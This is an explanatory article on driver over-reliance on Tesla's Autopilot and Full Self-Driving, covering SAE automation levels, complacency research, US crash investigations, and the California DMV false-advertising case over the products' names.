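# Driver over-reliance on Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: causes, crashes, safeguards and regulation

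## What Autopilot and Full Self-Driving do, and what they leave to the driver

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Each steers, accelerates and brakes at the same time, but needs a human in the driver's seat to watch the road and step in when the software makes a mistake. Engineers call this partial automation. Its characteristic danger is over-reliance, or depending on the system in situations it cannot handle. Drivers may stop checking software that has worked well for months, or they may overestimate it from the start. Tesla warns owners of this risk in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, writing, "Do not become complacent."

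### Who watches the road

The standard vocabulary for these systems comes from J3016, a standard first issued in January 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers. It divides driving automation into six levels according to how much of the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of driving, the machine performs. The task consists of steering, controlling speed with the accelerator and brake, and what engineers call object and event detection and response. This last part involves noticing, for example, that a lorry has stopped ahead or that a child is about to step off the kerb, working out what that means, and reacting in time. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) excludes from the task decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

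The names below are those of the current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | System does one, human does the other | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Human |
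| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System, but a human must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System, under set conditions, with no human standby |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System, wherever a human could drive |

Warning devices do not raise a car's automation level. A car with only blind-spot alerts stays at Level 0, because the human still does all the driving.

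Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2 systems, so the boundary that matters for them is between Level 2 and Level 3. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a short summary of the standard, singles out the same boundary: at Level 2 the human performs part of the driving task, and at Level 3 the system performs all of it. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the human must keep watch. The 2016 edition describes the system's detection and response as "limited" at Level 2 and "complete" from Level 3 upwards.

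A Level 2 car reacts to much of what is around it. Adaptive cruise control slows for the vehicle in front, and FSD stops at red lights. But the maker does not promise that the car will react to everything, so the driver is the only backup for whatever it misses, and cannot know beforehand what that will be. The driver therefore has to watch all the time, including during the long stretches when the software is handling everything correctly. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that when Autopilot meets an obstacle beyond its abilities and the driver is not paying attention, neither reacts properly, and the car often hits the obstacle at high speed.

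According to SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver must also decide whether it is appropriate to switch the system on, and must take back the entire driving task immediately whenever the need arises. Having to take over immediately is another difference from Level 3, where the system has to request help and allow the human some time to respond. At Level 2, a warning isn't guaranteed, and the driver may get no sign of a failure before it happens.

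The SAE levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work of driving, not how well the system drives. SAE calls them "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". A Level 2 system could drive a thousand miles without an error and remain Level 2, because its design still requires a person to watch for errors. This is why FSD is at the same level as Autopilot, although it does far more.

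J3016 also defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions its maker designed it for, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. Tesla lets owners engage FSD on any type of road, including residential streets, at any speed below 85 miles per hour (137 km/h). Its domain therefore includes crowded city streets but excludes driving at 90 miles per hour, even on an empty motorway.

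Using a Level 2 system within its operational design domain does not guarantee that it will cope without the driver's help. In the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the Model S owner's manual, Tesla warns that the driver may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections, all places where the company allows people to use the software.

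### From Autopilot to FSD

Tesla began taking orders for Autopilot in October 2014 and released the software in October 2015. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a chosen speed and slows to follow the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in the centre of its lane. NHTSA uses the name Autopilot only for the two running together. This fits the SAE levels, since cruise control alone is Level 1 and adding Autosteer makes it Level 2. From April 2019 until January 2026, Tesla included Autopilot in nearly every car it built, at no extra charge. For some years it also sold a middle tier, Enhanced Autopilot, which could change lanes and guide the car along a highway from on-ramp to off-ramp.

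Basic Autopilot follows a lane but does not turn left at a junction or find its way across a town. In 2016 Tesla started selling an option called Full Self-Driving that was supposed to do those things, although the company conceded at the time that the capability was still some way off. In October 2020 it gave a small group of customers FSD Beta, an unfinished test version that extended automated steering and navigation to local roads, including in city traffic, while the driver supervised. By September 2022 about 160,000 people in the United States and Canada had it, and that November Tesla opened it to every North American owner who had paid for the option.

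In 2024 Tesla dropped "Beta" and called the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). InsideEVs, a news site for electric cars, interpreted "Supervised" as an attempt to make clear that the car still needs human oversight. Tesla told owners in the release notes that the software "does not make your vehicle autonomous". It kept the words "Full Self-Driving", and regulators have continued to object to them. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the product has been called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe since October 2026.

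A driver starts FSD by tapping the "Start Self-Driving" button on the touchscreen. The car then tries to follow the navigation route, changing lanes, taking the correct forks, stopping at intersections, making turns, driving through roundabouts, and joining and leaving highways. Cameras on all sides of the car feed neural networks, which build a model of the surroundings and choose a path through it. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and the driving software now uses only camera images. The driver can turn FSD off by pressing the brake or turning the wheel. While FSD is on, the car checks whether the driver is paying attention, mainly with a cabin camera. Tesla still holds the driver responsible for speed and control "at all times", whether FSD is on or off.

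### What Tesla sells now

On 22 January 2026, according to CBT News, Tesla stopped including Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, in new vehicles sold in the United States and Canada. These cars still come with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, but a buyer who wants the car to steer must subscribe to FSD for $99 a month. The subscription turns a Level 1 car into a Level 2 car that will attempt to drive on almost any road. Buyers of new cars can no longer choose a system that only keeps the car in its lane.

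In Europe, Tesla stopped including basic Autopilot with new cars in the Netherlands in May 2026, soon after the Dutch authorities approved FSD, but German and French buyers still got it free at that point, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves Basic Autopilot features to paid FSD where available* (2026). Because Autopilot was standard equipment for nearly seven years, a very large number of older cars still have it and will for a long time.

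Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access users in November 2026. The first release, 15.0.1, went only to recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada (Schock, 2026, *Tesla FSD v15 startet*). Tesla has announced a wide release by the end of the year, but most subscribers still use an older version.

Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, when a driver has to step in to prevent something dangerous. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, pointed out that the company has not published how many miles the previous version covered between such interventions, or under what conditions. Depending on that starting figure, a 25-fold improvement could mean one critical intervention every 25,000 miles or one every 250,000, so the ratio alone is of little use to a driver trying to judge how closely to watch.

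The new version still needs a driver to supervise it. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla was promising unsupervised FSD in customers' cars for the following year. Some owners will need new hardware to get it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in April 2026 that cars with the company's third-generation computer, which it began fitting in 2019, cannot drive unsupervised, despite earlier assurances that they would.

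Tesla also runs a driverless taxi service, Robotaxi, which can be confused with Full Self-Driving because they share software. Schock (2026) notes in *FSD 15 ist da* that the release notes for customers do not mention autonomous driving, although Musk says version 15 also runs in the taxis. Even if the code is identical, the two are different kinds of system under SAE's levels, which depend on how driving tasks are divided between the human and the system. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no duty to watch the road and so cannot over-rely on the software in the sense used here. The crash record discussed below therefore excludes the taxis and covers only cars with a human supervisor at the wheel.

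### Who investigates when it goes wrong

Two federal agencies in the United States examine crashes involving these systems, and their powers differ a great deal.

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, NHTSA can issue vehicle safety standards and require a manufacturer to recall vehicles that don't meet those standards or have a safety-related defect, the transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG) told the Senate. The recall power has mattered more for Tesla. A vehicle can meet every standard and still have a defect, so NHTSA can act on a driver-assistance system even where no standard covers it.

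The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency best known for investigating plane crashes. Congress has charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country and significant events on highways, railways, waterways and pipelines. The NTSB determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent a repeat, but it cannot compel anyone, including carmakers and NHTSA, to follow its recommendations. It can investigate a single crash in depth, and it can criticise NHTSA as freely as the manufacturer.

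NHTSA investigates defects in stages, and a case's number shows its stage. An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation (PE), in which the agency's Office of Defects Investigation reviews complaints and crash reports for signs of a defect. If the office still suspects a defect, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis (EA), a more detailed technical inquiry. The main Autopilot investigation began as PE21020, preliminary evaluation number 20 of 2021, and became EA22002 the following year. During the engineering analysis, NHTSA sent formal requests for information to Tesla and rival manufacturers, reviewed crash data and video, tested cars and held technical meetings with Tesla.

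NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis. The agency does not always meet these targets. For example, engineering analysis EA22002 ran from June 2022 to April 2024.

An investigation may close without finding a defect, or it may lead to a recall. Most recalls are formally voluntary. The manufacturer files a report admitting the defect and offers owners a free remedy, often after NHTSA has made its view clear. Tesla filed its Autopilot recall, number 23V838, on 12 December 2023, after discussions with the agency. For a software fault, the remedy is normally an update that the car downloads at home, so the owner doesn't have to take it to a workshop.

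The manufacturer designs the remedy for a recall, and it may not work. NHTSA can then open a recall query (RQ) to examine whether the recall was adequate, with a target of eight months. For example, the driverless-taxi company Waymo filed a recall in December 2025. NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026, citing many reports of Waymo cars passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing.

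## Why people stop checking a system that usually works

Psychologists were studying how people supervise automatic machines long before any car could steer itself. They mainly studied pilots and plant operators, whose work increasingly meant watching equipment that rarely went wrong. Their research describes several ways this monitoring can fail. These failures have similar names, and one distracted driver may show all of them, but they have different causes and remedies.

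Vigilance decline is a loss of attention over time. Forty minutes into a night drive on an empty motorway, a driver who is looking ahead and trying to concentrate may still be slow to notice a lorry standing in the lane. A rest break would help this driver. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. It does not require tiredness, so a rest break would not help. After six months of trouble-free commutes, a complacent driver may start reading messages in the first minute of a trip.

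Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A driver who overlooks a red light because the car neither slowed nor chimed has made an error of omission. Following wrong output is an error of commission, such as letting the car move into an occupied lane without checking the mirror, assuming the car has detected any traffic there.

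Over-reliance is the broadest of these terms, and even an attentive driver can over-rely on the system. A driver who believes, perhaps because of the product's name, that the car will always brake for a stopped fire engine may see one in time to stop but brake too late because they are waiting for the car to do it.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Good automation can make the human's remaining work harder, as Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial processes such as those in chemical plants. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

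Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Industrial plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators do not check equipment effectively if it has worked well for a long time. Operators were traditionally made to log the readings so that they would keep looking at them, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

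The half-hour figure does not apply directly to driving, because a road gives a driver plenty to look at. In a Level 2 car, though, the driver is there to catch moments when the software is about to do something wrong, and those are rare.

Taking over is also difficult. Physical skills fade with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice, when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs to understand what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge reported that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that understanding. A driver who looks up from a phone may have a second or two to work out where nearby cars are and what their own car is about to do.

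Bainbridge argues that an automatic system must reliably handle by itself any failure that unfolds within seconds and without warning. If it can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. A Level 2 car leaves some failures of this kind to its driver.

Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously". She added that operators learn from dealing with frequent alarms, so the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most training. By the same reasoning, drivers get less practice at intervening as FSD needs less help.

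### Complacency in the laboratory

Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and other people's studies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the effect directly in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while software monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the software missed.

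*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the procedure in more detail and covers 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half the group and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, reliability switched between those two figures every ten minutes. Participants had ten seconds to notice each malfunction the software missed.

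The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer of the malfunctions that the automation missed. The changing-reliability group was catching more than 80% of them after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

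Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted a gap between the groups because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a view of a device when they first use it and stop re-examining that view if later experience fits it. The researchers were surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference as long as it stayed the same. People watched software that missed nearly half the malfunctions no more closely than software that missed an eighth of them.

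In the 1993 paper, participants who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for their attention. A car that steers itself doesn't give drivers another task, but they find their own. Even without one, they may look away from the road. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car and found long looks at the car's tablet display while the automation was driving.

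In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. A person with several things to do shifts attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, which reinforces the habit. The person may then not look at the raw information, or may look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate complacency.

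Participants in these laboratory tasks were in no danger, so they had less reason to check the software than a driver has. But the software failed at least twice every ten minutes, so they had frequent reminders that it was fallible. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in the 1992 report that complacency could still do harm when a system is between 99% and 100% reliable, a range they had not tested.

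Later researchers asked whether the amount of automation matters as well as its reliability. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared lighter with heavier automation. People with more automation performed better while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to resume the task by hand. They also had a poorer grasp of the situation. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people interpret information, as a blind-spot warning does, to choosing actions for them, as Autopilot does.

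Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that most of this evidence came from students doing simple laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. One of these tested air traffic controllers and found no effect on any of six measures. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own study of licensed nuclear plant operators, the operators' awareness of the situation was better with more automation. They accept the meta-analysis as a guide to simple work but not to complex work.

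Driving doesn't fit neatly into either category, because traffic is complex but most drivers have never trained to supervise software. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that studies of partial automation in cars have produced mixed findings on mental workload and glances away from the road. The laboratory work establishes that constant reliability can make people stop checking, but it doesn't show how much checking a particular driver will give up.

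### Trust that matches the system

Drivers cannot inspect the neural networks that steer their cars, so they have to decide how far to trust them. Much of the vocabulary for describing this trust comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, guided by trust but also by workload and people's confidence in their own skill. A driver may trust FSD but leave it off because they like driving.

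Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust (overtrust) leads people to misuse the system, and too little (distrust) leads them to reject useful help, as when a driver switches off a reliable emergency brake. Making drivers as suspicious as possible would therefore not calibrate their trust.

Drivers need to adjust their trust to the task and conditions because the system's abilities vary. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes greater from lesser ability, and "specificity" for how well it tracks particular functions and moments. A driver who trusts FSD equally everywhere has low specificity. The software may handle a motorway far better than a construction zone, and the same junction better at noon than with the sun low in the windscreen. Updates can also change what a car can do while the driver is still revising expectations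 of it, as Feng noted in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026).

People who are more trusting of automation can be better at catching its failures than wary people. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, though they say this needs further investigation.

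Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, put some of these ideas into equations. Their model updates a driver's trust, T, once a second:

T(k+1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

Here k counts the seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 on an easy road. The constant a determines how much of the driver's present trust carries over to the next second, b is the effect of the difficult road, and c is a steady push up or down. Perceived risk, R, and mental workload, W, follow equations of the same form with their own constants. The driver has the automation on whenever at least one of these conditions holds:

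T > θ(T), or R < θ(R), or W > θ(W)

Each θ is that person's threshold. Drivers keep the automation on if their trust is high, the risk seems low, or their workload is so heavy that they want help.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, with a = 0.98, b = −0.006 and c = 0.016. On an easy road, trust settles at c/(1 − a), which is 0.8. In a very long construction zone, it would settle at (b + c)/(1 − a), which is 0.5. If a driver enters the zone with trust at 0.8 and a threshold of 0.6, their trust falls below the threshold after 55 seconds. They then switch the automation off, unless low perceived risk or a high workload still favours leaving it on.

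Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each of 16 people aged 19 to 31 who drove a simulated Level 3 car. Trust, perceived risk or both governed most participants' decisions, and workload mattered for only one. The simulated automation never made a mistake, so the study did not measure how trust responds to mistakes. The model's only input is the difficulty of the road, so a year of trouble-free drives has no lasting effect on its output.

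In the model, "reliance" means only that the automation is on. The danger in a Level 2 car is that the automation is on while the driver isn't watching. Feng separates willingness to delegate from readiness to take over because a person can be willing to hand over control but unable to take it back.

### Why a clean record teaches a driver so little

Experience is a poor guide to how far to trust a system that rarely fails. Suppose critical failures, which will cause a crash unless the driver steps in, happen at random, on average once every 50,000 miles (an invented figure). A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year should expect 12,000/50,000 = 0.24 such failures a year. The chance of seeing none in a year is exp(−0.24), or about 79%. Over five years it is still 30%.

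A million such cars would have about 240,000 critical failures a year, but most owners would go the whole year without one.

A driver also learns very little about how good the software is from a year without a critical failure. If the software failed once in 500,000 miles instead of once in 50,000, the chance of a clean year would be about 98% instead of 79%. A driver who initially thought the two rates equally likely would be only 55% confident of having the better software after a clean year. The driver would need about 150,000 miles without a critical failure, or twelve and a half years of driving, to be 95% confident that such failures happen no more than once in 50,000 miles.

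This calculation spreads failures evenly over every mile, which makes the driver's task look easier than it is. Real failures cluster in conditions the software handles poorly. Someone who commutes along an easy road may see none for years and then expect the system to work just as well in fog or roadworks.

### When better software reduces the risk

Crashes that begin with a software failure happen at a rate of f × m per mile, where f is the number of critical failures per mile and m is the share that the driver fails to catch. Better software lowers f, but drivers then get fewer reminders to watch, so m may rise.

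The table uses invented figures to show what can happen.

| Software and driver | Miles per critical failure | Share the driver misses | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, attentive driver | 50,000 | 2% | 2.5 million |
| 10 times better, driver equally attentive | 500,000 | 2% | 25 million |
| 10 times better, driver checks less | 500,000 | 20% | 2.5 million |
| 10 times better, driver rarely checks | 500,000 | 50% | 1 million |
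| 100 times better, driver never checks | 5 million | 100% | 5 million |

When software fails less often, crashes caused by failures the driver misses become rarer only if the share of failures missed rises by a smaller factor than the software improves. If the software fails a tenth as often but the driver goes from missing 2% of failures to missing 20%, these crashes are as common as before. If the driver misses half, they are more common. The share missed can't exceed 100%, so starting from 2%, any improvement of more than fiftyfold reduces these crashes even if the driver stops watching altogether.

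The 25-fold improvement that Tesla claims for version 15 would not guarantee a benefit for drivers who originally missed 2% of failures. It would help them only if they now missed fewer than half. For drivers who originally missed 10%, any improvement of more than tenfold would help, even if they now missed every failure.

So a fall in vigilance does not by itself show that the roads have become more dangerous. The calculation also leaves out crashes that the software prevents by correcting the driver's mistakes. However, m cannot fall to zero, because some failures happen too fast for even an attentive driver to catch.

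### Is "complacency" a fair word?

Some of the behaviour called "complacency" may be sensible, although the word implies blame. People have limited attention, and giving all of it to equipment that hardly ever fails would be wasteful. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels a thirtieth of a mile during a two-second look at a phone. If a critical failure occurs once every 50,000 miles, the chance that one begins during that look is one in 1.5 million. To judge whether a driver was complacent, we need to know how often they should have looked, which we can't learn from a missed failure alone.

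Participants in the 1992 experiment had a particularly good reason not to watch the gauges closely. The experimenters asked them to supervise the automation, but also told them to focus on the fuel and tracking tasks because the gauges were automated.

The results partly answer this objection. Both groups received the same instructions, and the software was equally reliable on average for both. The group with changing reliability caught more failures and did no worse at tracking or managing fuel. The other group could therefore have watched the gauges better without doing measurably worse at its other tasks.

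When drivers judge whether it is safe enough to look away, they also leave out the risk to other people. If a million drivers each took one two-second look away per mile, about 8,000 critical failures a year would begin during those looks. Some of the harm would fall on passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars.

The objection is stronger when it is about blame. If people predictably stop checking under certain conditions, whoever creates those conditions bears some responsibility for the result. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to human factors itself, whose main remedies are training, procedures, design and automation. When Tesla warns owners not to become complacent, it is asking them to do by willpower what Bainbridge thought "humanly impossible".

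But research on complacency can explain it without blaming the operator's character. In the 1992 experiment, people checked the software less because its reliability never changed, a condition the experimenters had set. A carmaker likewise decides how visibly its system fails and what it leaves the driver to do. Drivers who know the risk and read their messages anyway may still be at fault, but their behaviour is also a foreseeable effect of the design.

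## Product names, advertising and what drivers believe

Drivers can become complacent as they use a system, but they can also overestimate it before they first switch it on. Someone who buys, rents or borrows a Tesla has probably already heard the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and may have seen the company's videos or Elon Musk's posts. If critical failures are rare, a driver who starts out trusting the system too much may use it for years before an experience corrects that trust.

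### What people think "Autopilot" permits

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research group, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers gave each driver the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, and asked which behaviours would be safe while each system was on. The five were Autopilot, Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). Interviewers did not mention the brands or describe the systems, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*.

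Of the survey respondents who heard the name "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for ProPilot Assist and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist, Car Throttle reported in *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*. Six per cent thought they could doze off with Autopilot on, according to Digital Trends. About 800 people heard each name, so the sampling error is only three or four percentage points. Teoh found that Autopilot had the highest share of respondents who thought the behaviour was safe for every behaviour in the survey, and that the other four names differed less from one another.

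More respondents thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. Yet Super Cruise allows this under the right conditions, while Tesla's manual called Autosteer a "hands-on feature".

Even with the modest name Traffic Jam Assist, about a fifth of drivers thought they could let go of the wheel, so a better name might reduce the number of mistaken drivers by about half, but many would remain. The effect of the word "Autopilot" is also hard to separate from the system's reputation. Interviewers didn't mention Tesla, but some respondents must have known that Tesla made the system and what people said about it.

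Tesla told Digital Trends that the IIHS survey did not represent owners or people who had used Autopilot, and that if IIHS opposed the name "Autopilot", it presumably opposed "automobile" too. Tesla was right about the sample, since few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. But people without experience are the right ones to ask about beliefs that form before the first drive. The survey can't show what owners believe after reading the manual and driving the car for six months.

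IIHS also did not observe anyone driving. To find out whether a name changes behaviour, researchers would need to randomly assign drivers different names for the same system, then record where they look and what they do with their hands. The effect of training would need a similar test, because drivers who can state a system's limits may still look away from the road.

Comparing owners of different brands is a poor substitute, because the systems differ in more than their names. Some stay on when the driver nudges the wheel, a design engineers call cooperative steering. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers with such systems were 40% to 48% less likely than other drivers to say they would drive hands-free in situations that would make most people nervous. These were stated intentions, and the drivers were not randomly assigned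 their cars, but the result suggests that design may matter as well as the name.

In April 2024, after comparing Autopilot with rival systems, NHTSA wrote that the name "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" rather than suggesting a Level 2 assistance feature, and that it may lead drivers to trust the automation too much. Other manufacturers generally used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the car work together. NHTSA did not estimate how many crashes the name may have contributed to.

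Tesla has long maintained that the name Autopilot refers to the autopilot in an aeroplane, which handles much of the flying but still needs a pilot. The comparison is fair, but it only helps buyers who know how much the crew still has to do when an aeroplane's autopilot is on.

### What Tesla and Musk tell the public

NHTSA returned to Tesla's public statements in July 2026, while investigating whether FSD warns drivers properly when glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras' view. The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) listed 15 statements, 11 from Tesla and four from Musk. All but one appeared on the social network X.

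A user asked Musk whether version 14.2.1 of FSD allowed them to text and drive, adding that they had been on their phone for an extended period. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." This leaves the driver to judge when it is safe to look away. Drivers may misjudge this even in light traffic, because a lorry could be stopped in the lane of an otherwise empty motorway.

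In another reply, to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." He also shared a video of a driver who made and drank an espresso with FSD engaged, leaned the seat back until the wheel was out of reach, and said, "I think I can even take a nap."

The only statement not on X came from Tesla's website, which advertised "FSD (Supervised) – Drives for You". A footnote in smaller print said that the driver must actively supervise and that the software does not make the car autonomous.

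NHTSA asked Tesla the same four questions about each statement:

1. Is it accurate and consistent with what Tesla designed the system to do?
2. Is it accurate and consistent with what the system has done in testing or on the road?
3. Does it imply more capability or automation than the system has?
4. Has Tesla revised or clarified it, or does it plan to, so that people are less likely to misunderstand or misuse the system?

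If Musk's answer about texting is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Tesla's manual, which makes the driver responsible at all times. If the answer is inaccurate, Tesla has to explain what it has done to correct it.

NHTSA also asked how Tesla tells customers about the system's limits in poor visibility, how well customers' expectations match those limits, and which activities are acceptable while FSD is driving. It gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply.

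In the list, NHTSA asks questions and does not find that any statement is false. The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes under investigation may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It did not say whether any of them had seen the posts.

### The California case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies that make or sell cars in the state and can suspend those licences for misleading advertising. It filed two accusations against Tesla in July 2022, one for each licence, although its later press releases give the date as November 2023.

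California's DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its accusation over Tesla's dealer licence, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022). It also objected to two descriptions on Tesla's website. In one, Tesla wrote that the system was designed for journeys "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In the other, Tesla told buyers they would only have to get in and tell the car where to go, or say nothing and let it look up the destination in their calendar.

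A lot of money depended on these claims. FSD cost $12,000 at the time, and Musk had said that June that Tesla was "worth basically zero" without it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022).

Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about its product names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers added that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. The administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

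A five-day hearing followed in July 2025. The ruling, described in Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, drew on Tesla's marketing and on surveys of people who had seen it. The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. It had also argued that the line about "no action required" described the future, but the judge pointed out that the line was in the present tense.

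The judge said the name "Autopilot" followed a tradition of using deliberate ambiguity to mislead consumers, but did not find it unambiguously false. A reasonable person could conclude from the name that the car does not need a driver's constant, undivided attention.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing, and the DMV dropped the threat of suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

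Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot", which the judge had found merely ambiguous, but kept "Full Self-Driving", which the judge had found false. It added "(Supervised)" to that name, and the DMV accepted the addition as a clarification. In 2022 the DMV had also said it would ask for Tesla to educate drivers better about the features' limits, but it mentioned no such requirement in either of its announcements about the ruling.

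It is not clear how much the case changed Tesla's products. The DMV says Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" after the accusations, but does not say the accusations were the reason. In *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, Petrow-Cohen (2026) describes the word "supervised" as a response to the ruling, but Tesla had adopted it in 2024, before the hearing.

Tesla removed Autosteer from new cars in January 2026, within the 60 days the DMV had allowed. But the DMV had asked only for a change in marketing in California, while Tesla changed the product across the United States and Canada. In its February announcement, the DMV credited Tesla with dropping a marketing term and did not mention the end of the product. Tesla also had a commercial motive, since it stood to gain FSD subscribers.

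Tesla complied with the order but sued to overturn it. In February 2026 it called the ruling "factually wrong" and "legally flawed", and asked the court to restore its right to use "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability".

### How far a disclaimer corrects a headline

In the lawsuit, Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". Its website and manuals carry such warnings, the car shows notices on its screen, and the driver must accept Tesla's terms before using the software. The central message is accurate and easy to understand, and an owner who has accepted the terms will struggle to claim that Tesla never mentioned supervision.

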